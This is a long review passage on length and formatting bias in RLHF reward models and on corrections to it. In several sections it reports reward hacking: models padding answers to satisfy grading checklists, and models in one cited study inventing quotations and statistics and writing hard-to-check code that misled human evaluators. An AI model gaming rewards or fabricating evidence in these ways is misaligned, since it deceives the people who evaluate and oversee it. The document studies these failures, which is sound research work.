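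People who like some colour or some empty space don't want as much as possible, so a reward that keeps increasing with either can push an image generator too far. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) reports that generators produced blank backgrounds when they were rewarded for pictures that compress into small files, which favours simplicity. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a generator trained on the reward model HPS drifted the other way, towards vibrant backgrounds and unrealistically saturated colours, while its score rose.

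Averaging causes trouble with images too. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the developers of HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, trained it only on pairs for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 percent. A pair that divides raters evenly, like the one in the second illustration, would be left out of the training data. Minority tastes are therefore unlikely to affect the model's scores, even when a user asks for something unconventional. When one prompt called for a noisy, badly lit picture without background detail, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that matched and 11.56 to a conventional one that didn't. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures can score between 10 and 15.

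Even for images, complexity explains only a little of what people like. *Beauty and structural complexity* (2019) cites an inverted U among 26 viewers of fractal images, with liking highest at intermediate complexity. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), a contrast-based measure of complexity correlated at just 0.17 with beauty ratings, and not at all once the researchers excluded pictures they had altered. A linear correlation can miss an inverted U, so the two results are compatible, but they give little reason to expect a strong effect in text.

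### Liking a picture and judging an answer

The main objection to applying the aesthetic account to chatbots is that liking a picture and judging an answer are different tasks. A person looking at grey circles can judge only their appearance, but someone who asks about dense bread wants a lighter loaf, and a dull answer can help them bake one.

The reasons PRISM participants gave support the objection. They rated, from 1 to 100, how much each of seven qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. Chen and colleagues report averages of 83 for both helpfulness and good writing, and 79 for factual content. Being "creative and inspiring", the quality closest to aesthetic interest, had the lowest average, 62.

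The best reply is that an influence can affect people's choices without appearing in their reasons. Length, for example, had the strongest link with PRISM ratings of any feature measured, yet its association with the reasons people gave was only about 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. The reasons were much more closely associated with people's impressions of the answer (0.55). Someone who enjoyed reading an elaborate answer might therefore think it helpful and sincerely give helpfulness as the reason. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that people often explain their choices with plausible theories about what should have mattered.

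This reply allows for an aesthetic influence, but arousal isn't the most likely one. Processing fluency fits the text results better, since raters like lists, which make an answer easier to take in, and dislike jargon, which makes it harder. Fluency can't explain why they like longer answers, which take more effort to read. For length, experiments or ratings of text directly support both the cue account and the plain view, while the arousal account relies mainly on analogy with pictures and music. A direct test would be to ask some raters which of two answers is more interesting and others which is more useful, at lengths from 50 to 1,000 words. If arousal drives the choices, raters' overall preferences should follow the judgements of interest, and both should start to fall at the same length.

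## How reward models learn the bias and training enlarges it

Raters usually have only a mild preference for longer answers, but a chatbot trained on their choices can end up writing long answers almost every time. Part of the change comes from the reward model, which may learn to reward length when raters chose the longer answers for their content. The rest comes from training the policy, which favours the highest-scoring answers, even when the margin is small.

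### Surface features as shortcuts

Length and formatting are much easier for a reward model to detect than correctness. The text alone shows that the elaborate bread answer has four numbered points. Recognising that a cool kitchen slows the dough takes some knowledge of baking, which won't help with a pair about tax law. Nearly every pair differs in length, so almost all of them affect how the reward model scores length, while very few depend on how yeast behaves.

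Length is also partly a sign of quality, because longer answers often contain more. A reward model that uses length therefore predicts raters' choices better than one that doesn't. If length were unrelated to quality and raters ignored it, the longer answer would win about half the time and training would give length no weight.

Preference data may not reveal whether raters preferred an answer for its length or its content. Suppose every useful fact about bread takes 20 words to state, and the answers in the training data contain nothing else. One reward model gives 0.5 points per fact, and another gives 0.5 points per 20 words. Both models give each answer in the data the same score, so more pairs of this kind could not show which model is right. But if the policy then writes an 80-word answer with one fact, the first model gives it 0.5 points and the second gives it 2.0. More generally,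 Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the dataset, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

Real data are more helpful than this example because they include some long, padded answers that lose to shorter ones. If such pairs are rare, though, getting them wrong adds little to the reward model's training loss. The policy can then produce as many padded answers as its own training encourages.

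### The arithmetic of amplification

Training can enlarge a preference even if the reward model matches the raters perfectly. Suppose raters see two equally good answers and choose the longer one 55 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that matches them scores the longer answer higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by e^(0.20/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.05, those odds increase by a factor of about 55.

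| β | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | Share of long answers if it starts at 50% | Share if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

Training amplifies the bias because the policy maximises a score rather than matching the split in raters' preferences. Similarly, a canteen cook who can make only one dish a day, and knows that 55 percent of customers prefer rice to potatoes, will serve rice every day.

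A length bonus of 0.20 is small next to a clear difference in content. If raters pick the better of two answers 70 percent of the time, that answer's advantage is 0.85 points, which a single bonus can't overturn. But if each extra 50 words adds another 0.20 points, 250 words of padding add 1.0, which is more than the advantage from better content. A policy that can't explain why the bread is dense can therefore still raise its score by writing more.

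Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when training makes a behaviour more common. They focus mainly on models that agree with users' false beliefs, but the result covers any measurable behaviour. Under the ideal policy, a behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(score/β) than the answers that don't. When β is small, a few very high scores dominate that average.

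For example, suppose half of a model's answers are long. The long ones score 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5, and the short ones all score 0.6. With β at 2, the share of long answers falls slightly, to 49.5 percent. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 96 percent, because training then strongly favors the highest-scoring answers, which are all long. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect the share of long answers to fall in both cases.

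Best-of-n selection has a similar effect without any training. If one answer in ten is long, the answers are otherwise equal, and the reward model gives long ones any bonus, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will be long 81 percent of the time.

### Comparing people with reward models

A reward model that exactly copied people's 55 percent preference for longer answers would still rank the longer of two otherwise equal answers first every time, as with the 60 percent preference for lists. Comparing how often the model ranks the longer answer first with how often people choose it is therefore partly misleading. A fairer comparison would convert each score difference into a probability with the logistic function and average the results, which gives 55 percent for both the model and people.

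Correlations can mislead in a similar way. A reward model that had learned only to give a tiny bonus for each extra word would produce scores that correlate perfectly with length. But neither problem can reverse a preference, so the disagreement over padding in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs needs another explanation.

Developers commonly judge a reward model by how often it ranks the preferred answer first, which doesn't measure the size of its score differences. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still train different policies, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. If one model gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.20 and another gives it 2.0, both rank it first. With β at 0.5, training on the first model multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 1.5, while training on the second multiplies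 them by about 55.

### Length in early reward models

Much of the later work on length bias builds on *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which studied three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of answers to open-ended questions, and Stack uses votes on technical answers from the Stack Exchange sites. RLCD is synthetic: a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions that made one better than the other. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a small Llama model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

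| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of the reward model's scores with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
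| Win rate, training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To find how much of the gain was not due to length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly any better after training, and longer answers accounted for all but 2 percent of the gain. The 2 percent figure is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger drift penalty kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was 15.1 percent. The method also counts any useful content that came with the extra words as a gain from length.

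They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. They had language models, prompted to imitate human raters, compare the resulting answers with the starting model's. Training on the formula produced almost the same win rates as training on the learned reward. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

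Length can't fully explain the length-trained policy's results, though the simulated raters may have favoured it. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 percent of the time on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. The formula must therefore have improved something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy reached the target by writing more descriptively. If so, "just length" understates the policy's improvement. The learned reward models still did little better than a word count.

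WebGPT also provides good evidence that reward models use length as a shortcut. Of the three datasets, it had the raters with the weakest preference for longer answers, but the reward model whose scores correlated most strongly with length. The model predicted only 61.5 percent of the raters' choices, so it had probably learned little else. On most pairs in all three datasets, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores throughout training. When they were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, including in most cases where they were confidently wrong.

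Later work suggests these results are less general than they seemed. Reber and colleagues found that simple comparisons greatly overstate the causal effect of length, and the correlations in the table are simple comparisons. Some recent reward models penalise length. But other researchers have since found similar problems with formatting.

### Formatting bias from a few hundred pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how few pairs it takes to teach a reward model to favour a format. They removed every pair containing that format from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs whose two answers differed only in bold text or lists, with the formatted answer always preferred. They tested each reward model on 200 similar pairs for each format.

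| Formatted pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even the 0.70 percent was at most about 500 pairs. These are ranking rates, so 88 percent doesn't mean the bonus for bold text was large. The experiment also made the bias unusually easy to learn, because the two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting and no other pair contradicted them. In ordinary data, formatted answers sometimes lose, so a few hundred pairs would probably have less effect.

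The result could still help explain why the reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues favoured lengthened answers, although a sample of the models' training data showed no clear preference for length. A small group of pairs in which the preferred answer consistently has a feature may influence a reward model more than the average over the whole dataset suggests. No one has tested this explanation on those models.

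Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model biased towards both formats to select answers and to train policies. Best-of-n selection modestly increased both formats. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text went from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. For training, they chose a different starting model that rarely used bold text.

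| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Both versions of DPO used 60,000 prompts. In the one-round version, the starting model wrote all the answers. In the three-round version, known as iterative DPO, the latest policy wrote new answers for each round. The reward model chose the best and worst of several answers to each prompt, and the policy trained on those pairs.

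Bold text was rare at the start, which probably explains much of the difference. If 0.4 percent of answers contain it, fewer than 2 percent of sets of five include such an answer, so the reward model can seldom pick one. Once 4.2 percent of answers contain it, 19 percent of sets include at least one. The researchers also measured drift in each round from the latest policy, not from the original model, so the multipliers can compound. In the ideal case, a 0.20-point bonus with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 in one round and by about 400 over three.

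The added pairs may not be responsible for all of the increase, since ordinary preference data can evidently produce frequent bolding too. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues list a public model that started from the same point and went through iterative DPO with a reward model trained on ordinary preference data. It used bold text in 41.5 percent of its answers, more than any of the deliberately biased policies.

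Formatting changed much more than ability. Over three rounds of DPO, the share of answers with bold text rose about seventyfold, while scores rose from 76.9 to 80.5 on school mathematics and barely changed on harder mathematics and programming. This supports the view of Zhang and colleagues that policies can change their formatting more easily than the quality of their content. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2 to 33.1 percent, but it's hard to tell how much the answers improved, because the judge was a version of GPT-4. In the tests of bold text, a GPT-4 model chose the bold version in 80 percent of pairs and the plain version in 1 percent, with the rest tied.

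### More convincing without being more correct

The simulated judges in these experiments may share the reward models' biases. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead used human evaluators and tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

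The researchers trained one reading model with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with simple tests. Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

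| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading models became more persuasive by arguing more consistently and inventing more convincing evidence. One backed a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Readers similarly give explanations credit for appearing to have content.

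The incorrect programs persuaded evaluators differently. Their logic was more tangled and they had fewer small named functions, which made them harder to follow. Evaluators therefore relied on running their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. The complexity seems to have helped by hiding errors, so evaluators need not have liked it. In Oppenheimer's experiments, hard-to-read prose lowered readers' opinion of its author, but those readers had no errors to find.

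Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading experiments. The code cut each passage to about a tenth of its usual length, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions were then impossible to answer. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98 percent of the time. The original team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, but didn't mention it in their paper.

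Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward experiment with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but their control supports this only in part. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as it had in the original setup, so the newer model or the added reasoning must account for some of the difference.

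They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The programming setup had milder faults. It truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code. The reading results show what can happen when a policy can't produce the right answer and its reward model can't identify one. They are weak evidence of how often well-designed training makes models misleading.

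### Longer answers under checklist grading

Answers can also grow longer when training doesn't use people's overall preferences. Some developers now write a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt and have a language model mark which items an answer satisfies. The reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. With their stronger grader, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

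Among 12,956 checklist items from 500 prompts, items carrying 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms, a particular fact or advice to see a doctor. Items carrying only 8.6 percent rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of the first kind that answers satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second kind that they satisfied fell slightly.

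Such a checklist encourages long answers. Suppose, for example, that it has ten equally weighted items, nine for facts to include and one for making no errors. If an extra sentence has a 10 percent chance of covering a missing fact and a 5 percent chance of introducing the first error, it gains 0.01 points and loses 0.005 on average, so adding it raises the expected score. After the first error, the accuracy item is already lost, and further errors don't lower the score. In the actual checklists, the starting model satisfied only about 36 percent of the items that tested correctness, so many of its answers had few correctness points left to lose.

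Three language models then compared the original model's medical answers with the trained model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original's on 78.4 percent without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

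The instructions for judging without the checklist probably widened this gap. Judges had to score conciseness, among other qualities, before giving an overall score, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The factual score also depended on the number of errors, so an answer three times as long would lose points even if each of its claims were just as reliable. This seems to be roughly what happened, since answers that satisfied more of the checklist items for including something made more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. Human raters might have judged the answers differently, but none took part in this comparison.

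Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the checklists' weights and the longer answers as a correlation. A direct test would train another model with more weight on avoiding errors and check whether its answers stay shorter, but they leave this to future work. The same incentive appears in a simpler case, *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), where a model names the emotions in a recording and is rewarded for how well its words match a reference list. The scoring ignores synonyms, so extra words can add a match without a penalty, and the model learned to produce long lists of emotions.

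## Corrections to the comparisons and the training data

Developers can try to remove the bias before it reaches the reward model, either by changing how people rate answers or by changing the preference pairs afterwards. Researchers have tested the second approach much more thoroughly.

### What raters read

Raters often don't finish reading the answers they judge, which makes the resulting preference pairs less informative. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 online workers compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three workers judging each pair. The text was blurred until a worker moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which words each worker read and for how long.

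Participants rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more towards the end, even though the answers averaged only about 136 words. They skipped more words in the answer they rejected (21.7) than in the one they chose (15.6). De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading. If so, length is easier to judge than content, because someone who stops halfway can still see how long an answer is but can't tell whether its second half is good. The study didn't test whether people who skipped more were more likely to choose the longer answer.

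Participants reread something in 54 percent of trials, most often the answer they went on to choose. Raters who reread tended to agree with each other more. Those who went back and forth between the two answers, or read more slowly, tended to agree less. A difficult pair could cause both hesitation and disagreement, so this doesn't show that slow reading harms judgement. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer, but did not test this.

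### Changes to the rating procedure

The simplest change is to tell raters to ignore length. No one seems to have measured its effect by giving the same pairs to raters with and without the instruction. In HelpSteer2, length and helpfulness were almost unrelated after the developers clarified their guidelines, but they changed several other things too.

Scoring correctness and style separately is meant to make it harder for polish to compensate for errors, but it did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023). Raters in that study judged deliberately flawed answers, and they favoured those with factual errors over those that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Separate scores may not have helped because a rater's general impression affects every score, as when the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues marked irrelevant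 answers as less factual.

Separate scores can reveal a conflict that a single choice between answers hides. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were longer than the losing ones, and that answers that did better in comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical items scored separately. A reward model trained only on the comparisons would learn the raters' preferences without detecting the safety problem.

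Scoring answers against a rubric also took longer than comparing them in *JudgmentBench* (2026), with a median of 4.73 minutes against 1.92, and the comparisons matched the intended order of quality better. But the better answers also tended to be longer, and about 66 percent of people's success above chance was associated with length. If they picked the better answer 80 percent of the time, for example, length would be associated with about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance. The test can't show which procedure is less biased, because people may have recognised the content that made those answers longer or simply favoured length.

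Using expert raters seems to help only a little. In MultiPref, experts favoured verbose answers nearly as much as non-experts did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that experts can also assess citations lazily, and recommends clearer criteria and reading tools that show raters the key passages of a cited source. No experiment seems to have measured whether such tools, or giving raters more time, would reduce the preference for longer answers.

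In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who heard answers were less sensitive to length than people who read them, and explained their choices more by the user's needs than by depth of content. Perhaps this is because listeners have to sit through extra sentences that readers can skip. But audio is impractical for code or tables, and listeners may undervalue useful detail.

In the same experiment, moderately consistent ratings required three or four raters per answer, and about nine raters gave good consistency for audio and nearly good consistency for text. Extra raters average out individual inconsistency but not a taste that most of them share. If people in general overvalue length, using nine raters instead of three triples the cost and gives a more precise measure of that preference.

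### Pairs balanced for length

Developers can also select which pairs to use without changing the rating procedure. If they keep only pairs with answers of equal length, length can't explain the raters' choices. But the reward model isn't trained to compare short answers with long ones, which it will have to do when it is used to train a policy.

Balancing keeps pairs of unequal length but makes the longer answer lose as often as it wins. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data in bins of 10 tokens, so that, for example, pairs in which the winner was 10 to 20 tokens longer were as common as pairs in which it was 10 to 20 tokens shorter. If the longer answer wins 60 percent of the time, balancing the data by dropping pairs removes at least a fifth of them.

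Balancing the data by length had mixed results. On Stack, the policy trained with balanced data wrote shorter answers than the starting model and did better in comparisons, but on RLCD the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length. Balancing makes longer answers win as often as they lose over the whole dataset, but length may still predict the winner for particular kinds of question, and a reward model could learn that. Few of the corrections that Singhal and colleagues tried reduced the correlation with length while keeping accuracy high.

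### Counterfactual data augmentation

Instead of removing pairs, developers can add new ones that contradict the bias. This is called counterfactual data augmentation. After showing that their reward models favoured padding and vagueness more than people did, Bharadwaj and colleagues used it as a correction, one feature at a time:

1. They labelled the chosen and rejected answers in existing preference pairs for a feature such as jargon.
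2. They selected pairs in which neither answer had the feature.
3. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it.
4. They trained the reward model further on pairs in which the original chosen answer beat the rewritten one. For jargon and structure, they mixed in some ordinary conversations from Chatbot Arena so that the training data wouldn't become too unusual.

Suppose a rater preferred the plain bread answer to one that said only "Try a hotter oven." The rejected answer might be rewritten in jargon as "Elevate the thermal parameters of the baking environment." Nobody needs to rate the new pair, because the rater already rejected the advice and the jargon doesn't improve it. For each feature, 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs were enough to change the reward models noticeably.

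Averaged over the five features, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the version with more of a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer first, hardly changed. The results differed greatly between features, as shown here in percentage points.

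| Feature | Change in how often models preferred the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |

The average fall in disagreement came entirely from vagueness and jargon. After the correction, the models favoured longer versions less often, but it is unclear whether they agreed with people about length more than before, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in disagreement runs from −17.8 to +11.0.

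Disagreement may have risen for structure and flattery because of overcorrection, in which a correction removes a feature's legitimate value or reverses the original bias. The models had preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often, so there was no excess to remove. Both rises are small enough to be due to chance, but the design makes overcorrection likely. The answer with the added feature always loses in the new pairs, so training on them can push the reward model past the point where it matches people's preferences.

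Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the models against length, jargon and vagueness together. The models' preference for the longer version fell from 60.1 to 45.2 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for people. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5 to about 23 percent, close to people's 20.9. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 percent, so correcting several features at once need not reduce benchmark performance much.

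The tests probably overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o followed the same rewriting instructions to make the training pairs and the test pairs. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon instead of needless jargon in general. A test with answers padded by people, or by another language model, would help to show which they learned. The paper also doesn't explain which pairs it used for the length correction. That correction labels the longer answer in every pair as having the feature, so almost no pair would pass the selection in step 2.

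### Pairs that separate content from length

The winner and loser in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs differ in content as well as in the added feature. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to control the two separately with two kinds of rewrite. The table illustrates them with one piece of baking advice: "A cool kitchen slows the dough, so let it rise until it doubles."

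| Kind of rewrite | Rewritten advice |
|---|---|
| Same content, different length | "It's worth bearing in mind that a cool kitchen tends to slow the dough down, so it's generally best to let it rise until it has doubled in size." |
| Same length, different content | "A cool kitchen changes the dough, so keep an eye on it throughout." |

Kim and colleagues began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. They discarded the original preference labels and had a reference reward model score the answers. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each answer several times, keeping the content but changing the length. The researchers classed a pair as length-biased if the reward model's ranking reversed in more than half of the new comparisons. They classed 47.4 percent of the pairs this way, though the figure would probably be different in a sample that included pairs won by the shorter answer.

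Kim and colleagues add two training pairs when the reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but scores B higher once A has been cut to B's length. The first pair labels B as better than the shortened A. The second labels A as better than a rewrite of the same length with different content, so that the model still learns to reward A's content. The full set contained about 412,000 training pairs.

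This depends heavily on the shortened answer keeping its substance. If A uses 300 words to explain six steps and B has 100 words, cutting A to 100 words may remove some of the steps. B might then deserve to win, but that wouldn't show that A had originally won on length alone. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to remove rewrites that changed the meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1 percent of the rewrites meant to keep the same content. GPT-4o-mini may have preserved the meaning almost every time, or the classifier may have missed changes.

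The labels are also uncertain because no person judged the new pairs. When the reward model wrongly prefers B to the shortened A, that error becomes training data. Rewrites with different content always count as worse than the original, but some were produced by elaborating on it, which can improve an answer.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model agrees with people who preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
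| Reward model's average on RewardBench | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Policy's win rate | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| Policy's win rate, adjusted for length | 19.0% | 37.2% |

The first two rows show that the correction removed a strong preference for length but gave the model little else to judge by. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on both tests. The method worked only when the researchers retrained the whole reward model. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, the first figure stayed at 24.8 percent.

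The policy did better than one would expect from those scores. Its answers became 45 percent shorter, and it won more often against a fixed opponent, Llama 2 7B Chat. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with ODIN, a correction to the design of the reward model, wrote answers of similar length but had an adjusted win rate of only 12.2 percent. Perhaps the corrected reward model is more accurate on its own policy's answers than on those in RewardBench. All the models had about three billion parameters, so a stronger reward model might give a clearer result.

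### Response-conditioned training

A reward model can favour long answers partly because its scores depend too little on the question. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* by replacing the prompts in a test set with the words "empty prompt". Their six reward models picked the preferred answer 56 to 64 percent of the time with the real prompts and 58 to 65 percent of the time without them, and they made the same choice both times in more than 85 percent of cases. The preferred answer was longer in about 60 percent of the pairs, so always picking the longer one would have done about as well.

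Their remedy reverses the usual comparison. Instead of comparing two answers to one prompt, the reward model compares two prompts for one answer. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y suits prompt x₁ better than x₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y)))

The second prompt is the original with a length instruction added. In the bread example, the rater chose the elaborate answer of 38 words and rejected the plain one of 29. Adding "Answer in 20 words or fewer" makes the chosen answer break the limit, so it should score higher with the original prompt. Adding "Answer in 50 words or fewer" to the rejected answer's prompt gives it a limit that it keeps, so it should score higher with the instruction. If σ is the logistic function, the penalty for these two comparisons is

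−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x + broken limit, chosen)) − log σ(r(x + kept limit, rejected) − r(x, rejected))

Training minimises its average together with the ordinary penalty on the original pairs.

Both comparisons are necessary. With only the first, a reward model could succeed by lowering the score for every prompt with a length limit, and with only the second, by raising it. With both, it can succeed only by checking whether the answer keeps to the limit. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, accuracy fell almost to the level of ordinary training, which also suggests that the benefit didn't come simply from more training data.

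The reason this should reduce length bias is less obvious when the prompt mentions no limit. Suppose a reward model gives every answer a fixed bonus per word. Each new comparison has the same answer on both sides, so the bonus cancels out and the penalty does not directly reduce it. The benefit must therefore be indirect. Perhaps the reward model learns to judge length in relation to the prompt instead of treating length as good in itself.

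To test this, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better answer longer and once with it shorter, so always choosing the longer answer would score 50 percent. Across the six models, accuracy was 54 to 61 percent with ordinary training, 56 to 68 percent with ODIN and 70 to 73 percent with the new method. The researchers then trained policies, some with PPO and some with a version of DPO that includes the same comparisons. The table shows how often a language model judged the trained policy's answer better than the starting model's.

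| Policy and training | Judged better, ordinary | Judged better, corrected | Average length, ordinary | Average length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, PPO with a 7B reward model | 40.3% | 49.3% | 597 | 277 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base, DPO | 33.5% | 45.4% | 517 | 208 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base, DPO | 46.3% | 58.1% | 436 | 202 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO | 42.5% | 64.3% | 248 | 205 |

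The corrected policies did better in every case while writing shorter answers. Because LLM judges tend to favour length, this is stronger evidence than a win for longer answers would be. But the ordinary policies all scored below 50 percent. Unless ties were common, ordinary training had made them worse than the models they started from, and so easy to improve on. Both Qwen policies in the table stayed below 50 percent even after the correction.

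As Cai and colleagues point out, the method doesn't need a language model to rewrite the training answers. A program can add the length instruction and check whether the answer's length obeys it, so there is no risk of a rewrite changing the content. They hope to extend the approach to other biases, but length is the easiest case. Checking whether an answer obeys "Avoid unnecessary jargon" requires judging what is necessary, and the model that judges this may have the same bias the developer wants to remove.

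### How much length is legitimate

These methods work only on features that someone has already named. Adding pairs against jargon won't stop a reward model from favouring emoji, and a developer who doesn't know about that bias has no reason to add pairs against emoji. Developers must also decide how much a named feature should count, and researchers have different targets. Kim and colleagues want length to have no effect when content is the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues want reward models to prefer a feature as often as people do. Cai and colleagues object to making score and length unrelated in every case, because length is part of an answer's quality when the user asks for a particular length.

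Bu and colleagues (2025) argue that the right length depends on the question, even when the user doesn't specify one. They say uniform balancing lowers accuracy where raters rightly want detail, so the correction should adapt to the question. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 80 percent of the time when a question needs a full explanation, and 40 percent of the time when it needs only a fact. Using only the question type and the answer lengths, a reward model could predict 80 percent of the choices for explanations by picking the longer answer, and 60 percent for facts by picking the shorter one. If a developer balances both types to 50 percent, training no longer encourages the reward model to use length for either, and predictions from length alone fall to chance.

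PRISM supports the premise, since participants gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. But some of the 80 percent in the example might come from raters who were impressed by length, and an adaptive correction that accepted all of it would preserve their mistake. Controlled comparisons like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues could help set a target for each type of question, but they would need many more ratings. Even with all types of question pooled, the existing estimate of how often people prefer the padded version has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

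## Corrections to the reward model and its scores

Developers can also leave the preference pairs unchanged and correct the reward model or its scores. Most of these methods estimate how much of a score is associated with length and remove that part. Some do so while training the reward model, others adjust the finished score, and the most recent ones change the model's internal calculations as it scores an answer.

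### Separate scores for length and quality

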